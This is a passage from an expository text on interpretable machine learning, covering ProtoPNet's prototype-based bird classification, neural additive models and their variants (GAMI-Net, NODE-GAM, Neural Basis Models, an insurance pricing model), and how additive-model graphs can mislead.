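In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) dropped the decoder and made each prototype represent part of an image. They presented the model, called the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one.

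Their main test used CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, who describe the dataset in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered the photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to check them. The workers also drew a box around each bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded visible attributes such as belly colour.

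The task is difficult because some species, including many sparrows, look almost identical even to expert birdwatchers, while birds of the same species can look very different in flight and on a branch. In 2011, the best method Wah and colleagues tried on whole photographs identified 10.3% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Another method reached 17.3% when they supplied the true positions of the body parts.

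ProtoPNet used the bounding boxes to crop the photographs and the species names as labels, but it did not use the marked body parts. This matters in practice because most image collections have labels for the whole picture but not for its parts.

### From a photograph to similarity scores

The backbone takes in a cropped photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Chen and colleagues tried backbones from three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and added two small layers to each. The output is a latent grid of 7 by 7 locations, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each location lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph. The network compares these 49 vectors, called latent patches, with its prototypes.

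Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. The network has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. A NeurIPS reviewer of *This Looks Like That* (2019) remarked that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something. A version with a VGG-16 backbone was 72.4% accurate with five prototypes per species, 76.1% with ten and 76.2% with fifteen.

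For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to all 49 latent patches and converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a small positive number. It prevents division by zero when a patch matches the prototype exactly, and it sets the highest possible score, log(1/ε). At large distances the fraction approaches 1 and the score approaches 0, so a poor match adds almost nothing, but its score is never negative.

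Suppose ε is 0.0001, the logarithm is natural and each vector has only two numbers. Let the prototype be (0.8, 0.3). A near patch at (0.7, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and a similarity of log(1.05 / 0.0501), or 3.04. A far patch at (0.1, 0.9) has a squared distance of 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 and a similarity of log(1.85 / 0.8501), or 0.78. An exact match would score 9.21, while a patch at a squared distance of 10, which is possible with longer vectors, would score 0.10. The score therefore rises steeply only when a patch is very close to the prototype.

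All these distances are in the latent space. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) questioned whether patches that are close in that space also look alike to people.

### Max pooling and the weighted sum

The 49 similarity scores for one prototype form its activation map. The network keeps only the highest score in each map, a step known as max pooling, and uses it as the prototype's score for the whole image. A prototype of a sparrow's head can thus match a head anywhere in the photograph. The final calculation does not use the position of each match in the grid, so it is unaffected by whether the best match for a head lies above the best match for a foot.

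The last layer turns the 2,000 scores into one total per species:

total for species k = Σ wkj sj

In this formula, sj is the score of prototype j and wkj is its weight for species k. Softmax then converts the 200 totals into probabilities. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, one head prototype from that species scored 3.954, while a head prototype from the similar Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. The clay-coloured sparrow's total was 27.895, and the other four species in the paper's diagram had totals between 4.7 and 5.7.

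This last step has the form of an additive model with no constant term. Its inputs are similarity scores instead of table columns, and it uses a straight line for each input where an EBM uses a curve. Anyone can check the sum, but the scores come from the unreadable backbone.

### Training stage one: shaping the latent space

The first stage of training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the cost on a random batch of images. The cost is

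cross-entropy + λ1 Clst + λ2 Sep

Clst, the cluster cost, is the average over all training images of the smallest squared distance between any latent patch of the image and any prototype of the image's own species. Sep, the separation cost, is minus the average of the smallest squared distance between any latent patch of the image and any prototype of another species:

Clst = (1/n) Σi min(j in own species) min(z in image i) ‖z − pj‖²

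Sep = −(1/n) Σi min(j in other species) min(z in image i) ‖z − pj‖²

In these formulas, n is the number of training images, z is a latent patch and pj is a prototype. Suppose the smallest squared distance between any patch in a photograph of a cardinal and any cardinal prototype is 0.2, and the smallest to any other species' prototype is 1.5. The photograph contributes 0.2 to the average in Clst and −1.5 to the average in Sep. Training lowers the total loss by pulling the closest patch towards the cardinal prototype and pushing all the photograph's patches away from other species' prototypes.

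The weights of the last layer do not change during this stage. When the stage first runs, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If a patch of the cardinal had a similarity of 4 to a Brewer's sparrow prototype, this would add 4 to the sparrow's total and take 2 from the cardinal's. The fixed weights and the separation cost both discourage prototypes that match features shared by many species. A prototype that represented a twig, for example, would match photographs of many species and raise the separation cost.

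ProtoPNet's separation cost was new, but its cluster cost resembles R2 in the earlier network, which also required each training image to have a prototype nearby. ProtoPNet has no equivalent of R1, which required each prototype to have a training image nearby. The second stage of training ensures this directly.

### Training stage two: projection onto real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that need not correspond to anything in a photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from any training image of the same species:

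pj ← the patch z that minimises ‖z − pj‖, over all patches of all training images of that species

Each prototype is then identical to the latent vector of one location in one real photograph, so the network can display that photograph, whereas the earlier design needed a decoder. Chen and colleagues enlarge the training set with altered copies of the photographs before training. *ProtoPNet*, the code package they released with the paper, projects prototypes only onto the unaltered crops, so the displayed example is never an altered copy.

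Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the network's predictions. The paper includes a theorem that limits the damage for images that the network classified correctly before projection. It says that the total for the correct species can fall by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and that the total for any other species can rise by at most the same amount. Here m′ is the number of prototypes per species, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that also determines how far the prototypes may move. If the correct species led the runner-up by at least 2Δ before projection, the prediction stays the same. The theorem holds under these conditions:

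- For every prototype, the image's closest patch is the same before and after projection.
- Projection moves each prototype only a small fraction of its distance from that patch. If δ is 0.5, the limit is about 22% for prototypes of the correct species, and slightly less than 18% for the others.
- Every prototype of the correct species already has a fairly close match in the image, at a distance of no more than √(1 − δ).
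- All species have the same number of prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for every other.

With ten prototypes per species, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 whatever the value of δ. The theorem therefore applies only to images on which the correct species leads by at least about 14 to 16 points. It also assumes a slightly simplified network in which the weights for other species are 0, whereas they are −0.5 when training first reaches this stage.

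Chen and colleagues say the cluster cost ensures that projection moves the prototypes very little. But this cost acts directly only on the prototype nearest to each image, so a prototype that is never the nearest could still lie far from any real patch. The finished network's accuracy is better evidence that projection did no serious harm.

### Training stage three: a sparse last layer

The third stage keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and adjusts only the weights of the last layer. It minimises

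cross-entropy + λ Σ |wkj|, summed over every species k and every prototype j that belongs to another species

Each of the 2,000 prototypes has a weight for each of the 200 species, which makes 400,000 weights. The penalty applies only to the 398,000 weights that connect a prototype to a species other than its own. As in the LASSO, many of these weights end up at zero or close to it. The penalty is meant to avoid explanations by elimination, such as "this bird is a cardinal because it does not have a sparrow's head", and leave each species with a short list of its own prototypes.

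This problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. The first stage lacks this guarantee, and its result can depend on the starting point. The third stage also improved accuracy. Training can cycle through all three stages more than once.

### How the network displays a prototype

A projected prototype comes from one of the 49 locations in a photograph. To show a person the corresponding piece of the picture, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the trained network and take the prototype's 7 by 7 activation map. They upsample the map to 224 by 224, filling in values between the original points, so that every pixel has a similarity value. They then draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of these values.

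The top 5% of a picture this size is about 2,500 pixels. If they form a compact block, the rectangle measures roughly 50 by 50 pixels, enough for a head or part of a wing. If they lie in two separate places, the rectangle must span both. Because the cut-off is a percentile, about the same number of pixels pass it however weak the best match is. A reader therefore has to judge the strength of the match from the similarity score.

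When the network classifies a new photograph, the display shows a box around the best-matching area, the prototype beside it, and the training photograph that the prototype came from. It can also overlay the enlarged activation map on the new photograph as a heat map. The method assumes that a location in the latent grid describes the area in the same position in the photograph, which *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) disputes.

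### A woodpecker, step by step

The paper's main example is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Chen and colleagues show the three strongest matches for that species and for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third match | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
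| **Red-bellied, total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded, first match | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second match | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third match | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | **16.886** |

A reader can repeat the multiplication in each row. For the head, it is 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669. The weights all started at 1, and the third stage of training raised them slightly. If ε were 0.0001 again, the head's score of 6.499 would correspond to a squared distance of about 0.0014 from the prototype, and the wing's score of 4.392 to a squared distance about nine times as large.

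The three visible rows for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929, slightly more than half of its total. The rest comes from rows the figure leaves out, mostly the species' seven other prototypes. The full explanation includes those rows too, but ten rows per species are still manageable. The full list also shows how much a species' score depends on any one match. Without the head match, the red-bellied woodpecker would have 25.067 points, still well ahead of the red-cockaded woodpecker.

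Softmax converts the gap of 15.85 between the two totals into a ratio of e to the power of 15.85, so the network assigns the red-bellied woodpecker a probability more than seven million times that of the red-cockaded one. This ratio does not by itself show how likely the network is to be right, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the similarity scores were meaningfully related to the confidence of the prediction.

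Chen and colleagues also looked for the patches in the whole dataset that were closest to a given prototype. For one prototype, these mostly showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses, for another the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and for a third the feet of gulls. Prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of species usually showed background. The team could remove these prototypes automatically, but the separation cost had not kept every prototype on the bird.

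### Accuracy in 2019

To measure how much the prototypes reduced accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary network with each backbone on the same cropped photographs. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
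| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network with both VGG backbones, where the ordinary network was weakest, and less accurate with the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. The best ordinary network reached 82.3% and the best ProtoPNet 80.2%, so someone free to choose the backbone would have lost about two points by using ProtoPNet. Standard deviations between runs were 0.4 points or less, and most of the differences are too large to be explained by the starting point.

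Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets, with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 backbones, raised the accuracy to 84.8%, close to the roughly 85% scored by the best specialised bird classifiers of the time that also used the bounding boxes. The combined network keeps the same readable form, but each species has thirty prototypes to check instead of ten. Combining networks usually makes black boxes more accurate too, and the paper's table does not include a combination of three ordinary networks, so the 84.8% doesn't show that a network can use prototypes without losing accuracy.

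Cropping to the boxes improved accuracy considerably. Without cropping, single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and a combination of three scored 80.8%. The best other network in the paper's comparison, MA-CNN, scored 86.5% on whole photographs. On a second dataset, of 196 car models, ProtoPNet was within 3 percentage points of the ordinary networks, and a combination of three scored 91.4%, compared with 92.8% for MA-CNN.

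Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that some of its photographs also appear in ImageNet, a much larger collection that researchers use to pretrain networks. ProtoPNet's backbones started from filters trained on ImageNet, which may have included some of the test photographs. This could inflate all these absolute figures, but it matters less for the comparison between ProtoPNet and ordinary networks if both started from the same filters.

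### The claim to a built-in explanation

The accuracy figures mattered to Chen and colleagues because ProtoPNet also showed which stored examples the parts of an image resembled, which other networks did not. By 2019 many image classifiers already used attention to highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the decision. They could highlight a bird's head, but they did not show which known bird the head resembled. Researchers could look for similar training patches afterwards, but that would be a post-hoc explanation, like the nearest-example method that Lipton described.

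The similarity scores, weights and totals are the last steps of ProtoPNet's prediction, so changing any of them changes the result. That part of the explanation is faithful by construction, like the terms of a GAM. This does not apply to the rectangles, which the display procedure draws separately and the network does not use to classify the bird. Chen and colleagues did not make this distinction when they wrote that the network's explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc".

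## Neural additive models, 2020–2022

A neural additive model (NAM) is a GAM in which each shape function is a small neural network, so a reader can inspect every term of the score, as with an EBM. ProtoPNet, by contrast, uses a large network and makes only its last steps readable. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues proposed the NAM in *Neural Additive Models* (2020), partly because far more researchers work with neural networks than with tree-based GAMs, and the hardware and software for neural networks are better. The team included Caruana, who led the pneumonia study.

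Generalized additive neural networks, from 1999, were a precursor to neural additive models. They usually had one hidden unit per feature, and an analyst had to study plots to decide whether to add more, which prevented automated training.

### One network for each feature

Each network in a NAM takes the value of one feature and outputs one number, that feature's contribution to the score. The model adds these numbers and a constant to get the score. In one of the two standard versions, each network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which gives 6,401 adjustable weights per feature.

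A NAM trains all its networks together by gradient descent, whereas an EBM builds its curves in turn. For each batch of 1,024 cases, the software adjusts every network's weights to reduce the error of the total prediction. Agarwal and colleagues also shift each curve so that it averages zero, as in the pneumonia model, so a positive value always means a higher score than the baseline.

A network with 6,401 weights is hard to interpret directly, but it has only one input, so a graph of its output across that input's range shows everything it can do. A post-hoc curve for a black box usually shows an average effect over many cases, and the effect in any one case may differ. In a NAM the effect cannot differ, because the network for temperature, for example, never receives the patient's age. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction.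 They add that the graphs do not show why the data have a certain pattern, or what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's fever.

Averaging the scores of several NAMs preserves this exactness, since the average of several curves is another curve. The paper's graphs show each model's curve as a thin line, so a reader can see where the models disagree. The background shading shows the amount of data.

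### Sharp jumps and the exp-centred unit

Shape functions sometimes need sudden jumps to fit real data. MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records, includes a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The risk of death drops sharply where this measure is 332. Staff often skipped the measurement when a patient seemed healthy, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. Many low-risk patients therefore have exactly that value, and a smooth curve would miss the drop in risk there.

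Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. To see whether such networks can fit jumps, Agarwal and colleagues created a very jagged dataset. They took 100 evenly spaced values of x between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability of "yes" between 0.1 and 0.9, and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels for that value. They tested only whether a network could memorise these 10,000 cases. A network with 1,024 ReLUs in one hidden layer still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did one with three hidden layers.

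Neighbouring values of x are 0.02 apart, and the logit can move from −2.2 to +2.2 between them, a slope of more than 200. Networks of this size can represent such a curve, but training did not produce it. The problem disappeared when the team computed each training step from all the cases instead of a batch, so the obstacle was the usual method of training on batches.

Their solution was the exp-centred (ExU) unit:

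h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

Here b sets where the unit switches on, w is a weight and f is the non-linear function. The unit multiplies its input by e^w, whereas an ordinary unit multiplies it by w. If w is 4, the slope is 54.6, and raising w by 0.1 increases it to 60.3. An ordinary unit's weight would have to grow by 5.7 for the same change.

The experiments used a ReLU capped at 1 for f, so the unit's output is 0 up to b, then rises to 1 and stays there. When w is 4, the output goes from 0 to 1 over an input range of 0.018. This is less than the gap between neighbouring points in the synthetic data, so one unit can add a step without changing the slope of the rest of the curve. With standard starting weights, ExU networks failed too, so Agarwal and colleagues started the weights at around 3 to 4. The networks then fitted the jagged data far better than ordinary ones.

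A network that can fit any jump can also fit noise, and most real curves are smooth with only a few jumps. The training loss therefore includes two penalties:

prediction error + λ1 (1/K) Σ fk(xk)² + λ2 (size of the weights)

K is the number of features. The first penalty keeps each curve close to zero unless the data support a larger effect, and the second discourages large weights. Training can also use dropout, which switches off random hidden units at each step, so the finished curve resembles an average of many curves that are each more jagged. Feature dropout switches off whole networks, which tends to spread an effect across correlated features. The team averaged 20 NAMs, each trained on a different random split of the training data.

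ExU units made less difference on real data than on the synthetic dataset. When Agarwal and colleagues tuned their models on five real datasets, ExU units did better on two and ordinary ReLUs on three. The two were MIMIC-II, where both kinds of unit had an AUC of about 0.829 before model averaging, and credit-card fraud, where ExU units reached 0.980 and ReLUs about 0.974. In *NODE-GAM*, Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) found that most of the advantage on the fraud data appeared only after averaging many models. A single NAM scored 0.975 with ExU units and 0.973 without. They concluded that the two kinds of unit are probably about equally accurate.

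### Accuracy on four datasets

The main comparison used four prediction tasks: death in intensive care (MIMIC-II), credit-card fraud (the data from the InterpretML comparison), house prices in Californian districts, and the credit scores of loan applicants (FICO). The unrestricted network had ten hidden layers of 100 units and could combine features freely. The EBM had no pairwise terms. Higher figures are better for MIMIC-II and fraud. The housing and FICO figures are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

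| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Credit fraud (AUC) | California Housing (error) | FICO (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

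Agarwal and colleagues describe their AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is different from the ordinary AUC. The description is probably a mistake, because Chang and colleagues reprint the NAM figures simply as AUC, and the fraud figures are close to the ordinary AUCs in the InterpretML comparison.

The NAM and the EBM differed by less than one standard deviation on every dataset, so replacing trees with networks made little difference to accuracy. Both easily beat linear models and single trees, except on the fraud dataset, where logistic regression was nearly as good.

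The comparison with black boxes varies more across datasets. On MIMIC-II, the NAM almost matched the unrestricted network (0.830 against 0.832), although XGBoost beat both. The NAM's error was 14% larger than the network's on housing (0.562 against 0.492), a gap several times the variation between test runs, and 5% larger on FICO.

### Why housing is harder

Location is a likely source of error. The NAM's longitude curve jumps near 122.5°W and 118.5°W, the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. But the curve adds the same amount for every district at a given longitude, including districts hundreds of kilometres north of Los Angeles. The latitude curve cannot correct the predictions for those districts without also lowering the predicted price of every other district at the same latitude. A joint term for latitude and longitude, shown as a heat map, would avoid this problem.

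*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, NeurIPS 2022) compares NAMs trained on the housing data with and without pairwise terms for all 28 pairs of its eight features. The pairwise terms cut the error from 0.572 to 0.492, slightly below the 0.501 of the paper's unrestricted network. They also cut an EBM's error from 0.559 to 0.492.

Interactions between pairs of features therefore account for the whole gap between the NAM and the unrestricted network. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from latitude and longitude, because all the pairs were added at once. XGBoost still did better, with an error of 0.443, so the network was not the best black box on these data.

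Pairwise interactions add little on some other datasets. On a version of the FICO data for classifying applicants, the NAM's AUC was 0.799 with or without them, and the unrestricted network and XGBoost both scored slightly lower.

### Training a NAM as part of a larger model

A NAM offers little over an EBM in accuracy. Its main advantage is that it is differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how a small change to any weight affects the output. Gradient descent can therefore train a NAM together with other networks. It cannot train ordinary decision trees this way, because their predictions change abruptly when a cut moves past a data point.

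NAMs can be used for multitask learning, in which a single model learns several related predictions. Each feature has several small networks, and each task has its own weights for adding up their outputs, so there is still one curve per feature for each task. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six made-up tasks that shared the effects of two features and differed in the effect of a third. With 2,500 training examples, the multitask NAM had an average squared error of 0.712, 34% lower than the 1.083 for separate NAMs.

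A multitask NAM trained on the COMPAS data from Broward County treated reoffending by men and by women as two tasks. Compared with an ordinary NAM, it raised the AUC from 0.735 to 0.737 for men and from 0.716 to 0.723 for women, gains well within the variation between test runs. The ordinary NAM gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants, but its single curve for both sexes mostly described men, who make up 81% of the data. In the multitask version, the curve for men looked much the same, but the one for women gave a lower risk to Black women, and a higher risk to white and Hispanic women, than to men of the same groups. The severity of the charge also mattered almost twice as much for women.

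Agarwal and colleagues suggest correcting the racial pattern by deleting the curve for race after training, though they acknowledge that this would lower the AUC. Leaving race out from the start could let correlated features take over its effect, as with asthma in the pneumonia study.

In the other example, which concerns Covid-19, one model uses the treatments a patient received to predict their risk of death, and a NAM sets that model's parameters from the patient's characteristics. Training compares the predicted deaths with the actual ones and passes the error back through the first model to the NAM, which is possible only if both are differentiable. The NAM's curves show how the estimated benefit of each drug varies with patients' characteristics.

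In data on more than 3,000 patients, the estimated benefit of anticoagulants and anti-inflammatory painkillers fell as a blood marker of inflammation rose, while the estimated benefit of steroids increased slightly. The team considered this medically plausible but did not compare the estimates with a clinical trial. Doctors may have given certain drugs to sicker patients, in which case the curves could mislead in the same way as the asthma term.

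### GAMI-Net: a short list of pairs

The housing results suggest that a NAM needs some pairwise terms, but a model with every possible pair quickly becomes unreadable. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) introduced a network that selects which pairs to include. It appeared at almost the same time as the NAM and grew out of earlier networks by the same team. The model has a small network for each single feature and a two-input network for each selected pair, and it is trained in three stages.

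1. The software trains the single-feature networks together and ranks them by how much their output varies. It adds them back one at a time, strongest first, and keeps the shortest list whose error on held-out data is within 1% of the lowest.
2. It ranks pairs with the FAST method from the GA2M, considering only pairs in which at least one feature survived the first stage. It trains up to 20 of them on the remaining errors and prunes them in the same way.
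3. It retrains everything that is left together.

A further difficulty is that the same effect can sit in two places. The influence of temperature on bicycle hire, for example, could appear in the curve for temperature or in the heat map for temperature and hour, and the predictions would be identical. GAMI-Net therefore adds a penalty for overlap:

Ω = | (1/n) Σ hj(xj) fjk(xj, xk) |

The sum runs over the n training cases, hj is the curve for one feature, and fjk is the heat map for that feature and another. When Ω is close to zero, the heat map shows only effects that the curve cannot represent, a property that Yang and colleagues call marginal clarity.

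GAMI-Net's selection of features and pairs was tested on synthetic data with 100 features, 94 of them pure noise. With 10,000 cases, it kept exactly the six relevant features and the two true pairs. Its error was 1.04, close to the minimum of 1.00 set by noise in the outcome. XGBoost had an error of 1.63. An EBM kept all 100 features and 20 pairs, and had an error of 1.80. The true curves were smooth, which favoured networks over trees.

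Including pairs of features greatly reduced error on real records of hourly bicycle hire in Washington. A spline-based GAM without pairs had an error of 100.2, compared with 57.5 for an EBM with 20 pairs and 53.7 for GAMI-Net. One of the stronger pairs was hour and working day, since commuters create morning and late-afternoon peaks that are absent at weekends. An unrestricted network still did better, at 43.4. Across 20 further datasets, Yang and colleagues found no consistent winner between GAMI-Net and the EBM. GAMI-Net's main advantage over the EBM was therefore a shorter and clearer model.

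### NODE-GAM: trees that gradient descent can train

Chang and colleagues kept the trees but made them differentiable, starting from NODE, a black-box network built from layers of soft decision trees. All branches at the same depth of a NODE tree apply the same test. Each test uses a weighted mixture of features instead of a single feature, and a gradual threshold instead of a sharp cut, so gradient descent can adjust both the weights and the threshold.

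NODE-GAM turns NODE into a GAM by making each tree use the same weighted mixture of features at every split. Training gradually sharpens this mixture over the first 4,000 steps, until a single feature has all the weight. Gates between the layers connect only trees that use the same feature. In the version with pairwise terms, each tree ends up with at most two features, so training chooses the pairs and no separate ranking by FAST is needed.

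NODE-GAM was about as accurate as an EBM on eight datasets of ordinary size. Its advantage appeared on six larger ones, with half a million to 11 million cases. On a machine with 120 gigabytes of memory, the spline-based GAM ran out of memory on five of them, and the EBM could not handle one that had 2,000 features. On the five datasets the EBM could handle, NODE-GAM with pairs had errors 3.6% lower on average than the EBM with pairs. The largest gain was on Higgs, a particle physics dataset, where NODE-GAM misclassified 25.7% of cases and the EBM 27.7%. The original NODE misclassified only 21.0%, which suggests that interactions among three or more features matter in that dataset.

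NODE-GAM also doesn't need to average many models. Single NAMs scored slightly lower on all three datasets that Chang and colleagues compared, though by less than one standard deviation. Like other neural networks, NODE-GAM can also learn from unlabelled cases. The team hid 15% of the feature values, trained the model to fill them in, and then trained it on a small number of labelled cases. This improved accuracy by up to 6% on all but one of the datasets they tried.

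Larger models are harder to read. Chang and colleagues count 154 interactions in their MIMIC-II model, but its 17 features form only 136 pairs. Adding the 17 single-feature curves and the constant gives 154, so the model probably used every available pair. A doctor could review the 56 graphs of the pneumonia model, but reviewing nearly three times as many would be much more work.

### Neural Basis Models: shared curves

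A NAM needs a separate network for every feature, so it grows quickly on wide datasets. In a Neural Basis Model (NBM), all features share one network that produces a set of basis curves, usually 100, and each shape function is a weighted sum of them:

fi(xi) = Σk aik hk(xi)

The curves hk are the same for every feature, and only the weights aik differ. Each feature's contribution still depends on that feature alone, so the graphs remain exact.

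In the standard set-up, a NAM has 6,402 parameters per feature, while an NBM has 62,820 for the shared network and 101 more per feature. With ten features, each has about 64,000 parameters. With a thousand, the NAM has 6.4 million and the NBM about 164,000. Radenovic and colleagues found that NBMs processed four to seven times as many cases per second as their own optimised NAMs, and that NBM curves varied less when the model was retrained. NBMs were slightly more accurate than NAMs on all the datasets where both ran, and they could handle a news-article dataset with 146,016 word features.

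One test used the bird photographs on which Chen and colleagues had tried ProtoPNet. An ordinary convolutional network first scored each photograph for 278 attributes, such as orange legs or striped wings, and the NBM classified the bird from these scores. It was right 76.8% of the time, the same as an unrestricted network given the same scores. Adding terms for pairs of attributes raised this to 77.7%, but 278 attributes form 38,503 pairs. This approach offers another way to apply additive models to images, but it needs training pictures with labelled parts, which ProtoPNet does not. The attribute scores also come from a network that people can't interpret.

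Radenovic and colleagues claim that NBMs with pairwise terms match or beat black boxes on six of their seven datasets. They report that these NBMs beat the unrestricted network on five, though XGBoost had a lower error than both on one of the five, housing. For the sixth, a set of news articles, they report no model with pairs, and the NBM without them was 84.5% accurate and the unrestricted network 84.9%. The exception they name is a dataset on forest types, where an NBM with pairs was 89.1% accurate and the unrestricted network 96.9%. Adding groups of three features raised the NBM's accuracy to 96.3%, but they concede that people cannot interpret such terms because they are very hard to draw.

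### Pricing insurance, 2025

Insurers usually set prices with generalized linear models. Actuaries have been slow to adopt neural networks because regulators, customers and shareholders have an interest in how an insurer sets a premium. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapted the NAM to this setting. Their Actuarial Neural Additive Model has a small network for each rating factor, such as a driver's age, and for each selected pair of factors.

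They argue that interpretability has no single definition, so each industry should list its own requirements and build them into the model. Some requirements restrict the form of the model, such as the rule that every effect must be visible as a separate term. Others become penalties:

average prediction error + Σ ωj Pj

Each Pj measures how far the model departs from one requirement, and ωj reflects how much accuracy the insurer will give up to meet it. The requirements include sparsity, smoothness and monotonicity (a curve only rises or only falls). For example, an insurer might require that the premium never goes down as the number of past claims goes up.

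The demand for smoothness reverses one of the original aims of the NAM. Agarwal and colleagues invented a unit that let their curves jump, because jumps in hospital data often reflected something real. An insurer would find it hard to justify a sudden price rise between the ages of 44 and 45 to a customer, even if the claims data contained it. Laub and colleagues report that their model predicted claims better than traditional actuarial models and black boxes in most of their comparisons, on synthetic and real insurance data.

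## How the graphs of additive models can mislead, 2020–2026

An additive model's graphs can match the model exactly and still mislead the people who read them. This is true whether an insurer forces the curves to be smooth or a hospital team lets them jump. Most people want more from a graph than the model's arithmetic, such as which features matter most, whether the model treats some groups differently, or what the data show about a disease.

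### One set of predictions, several sets of graphs

The formula y = 1 + 4x1 + 2x2 + 2x1x2 exactly fits the four rows of the worked EBM example. In this formula, changing x1 from 0 to 1 seems to add 4. In the centred model that boosting produced, x1 contributed −2.5 or +2.5, a difference of 5. The table shows both versions and a third, and all three make the same predictions.

| Version | Constant | Effect of changing x1 from 0 to 1 | Effect of changing x2 from 0 to 1 | Pairwise term for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
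|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise term applies if both are 1 | 1 | +4 | +2 | 0, 0, 0, +2 |
| Pairwise term applies if either is 1 | 1 | +6 | +4 | 0, −2, −2, −2 |
| Centred | 4.5 | +5 | +3 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the two features reinforce each other, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that they partly cancel out. According to *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019), such contradictions arise because amounts can be moved between a heat map and the curves for its two features without changing any prediction.

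Their solution is to let a pairwise term contain only what the single-feature curves cannot represent. The functional ANOVA, a standard way of splitting a function into a constant, single-feature effects, pairwise effects and so on, does this by requiring every curve, and every row and column of every heat map, to average zero. For a given data distribution, only one version of the model meets this requirement, except in degenerate cases.

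Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm reaches the centred version by shifting the row and column averages of each heat map into the curves. In the first version, the row of the heat map where x1 is 1 contains 0 and 2, which average 1. The algorithm subtracts 1 from both cells and adds 1 to the curve for x1 at that value, which raises the effect of x1 from 4 to 5. The columns now average −0.5 and +0.5. The algorithm moves these averages into the curve for x2, which raises the effect of x2 from 2 to 3. It then moves the averages of the two curves into the constant, which becomes 4.5. Starting from the second version gives the same result.

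One pass is enough when all the cells have equal weight. With unequal weights, the algorithm has to repeat its steps, though the first pass moved almost everything in Lengerich and colleagues' simulations. The algorithm works on any tree-based additive model after training. GAMI-Net penalizes overlap during training for a similar purpose.

Purification still requires the analyst to choose how to weight the cases, because the averages it uses depend on those weights. If x2 were 1 in 90% of cases, independently of x1, the purified effect of x1 in the example would be 5.8 instead of 5. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, weights taken from the training data and a mixture of the two, and the choice sometimes changed the curves considerably. They argue that the true distribution should be used, but analysts rarely know it.

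Their clearest example uses the California housing data. In an XGBoost model limited to pairs of features, the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. This happened because the heat map included some of the general effect of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, and purification fixed it.

EBMs are less prone to this problem because they fit all the single-feature curves before any pairs, but they do not avoid it entirely. On MIMIC-III, a later collection of intensive-care records, purification hardly changed a GA2M's curve for age but substantially changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement that appeared in many pairwise terms. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, so the heat maps had been hiding noise.

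### When one feature can stand in for another

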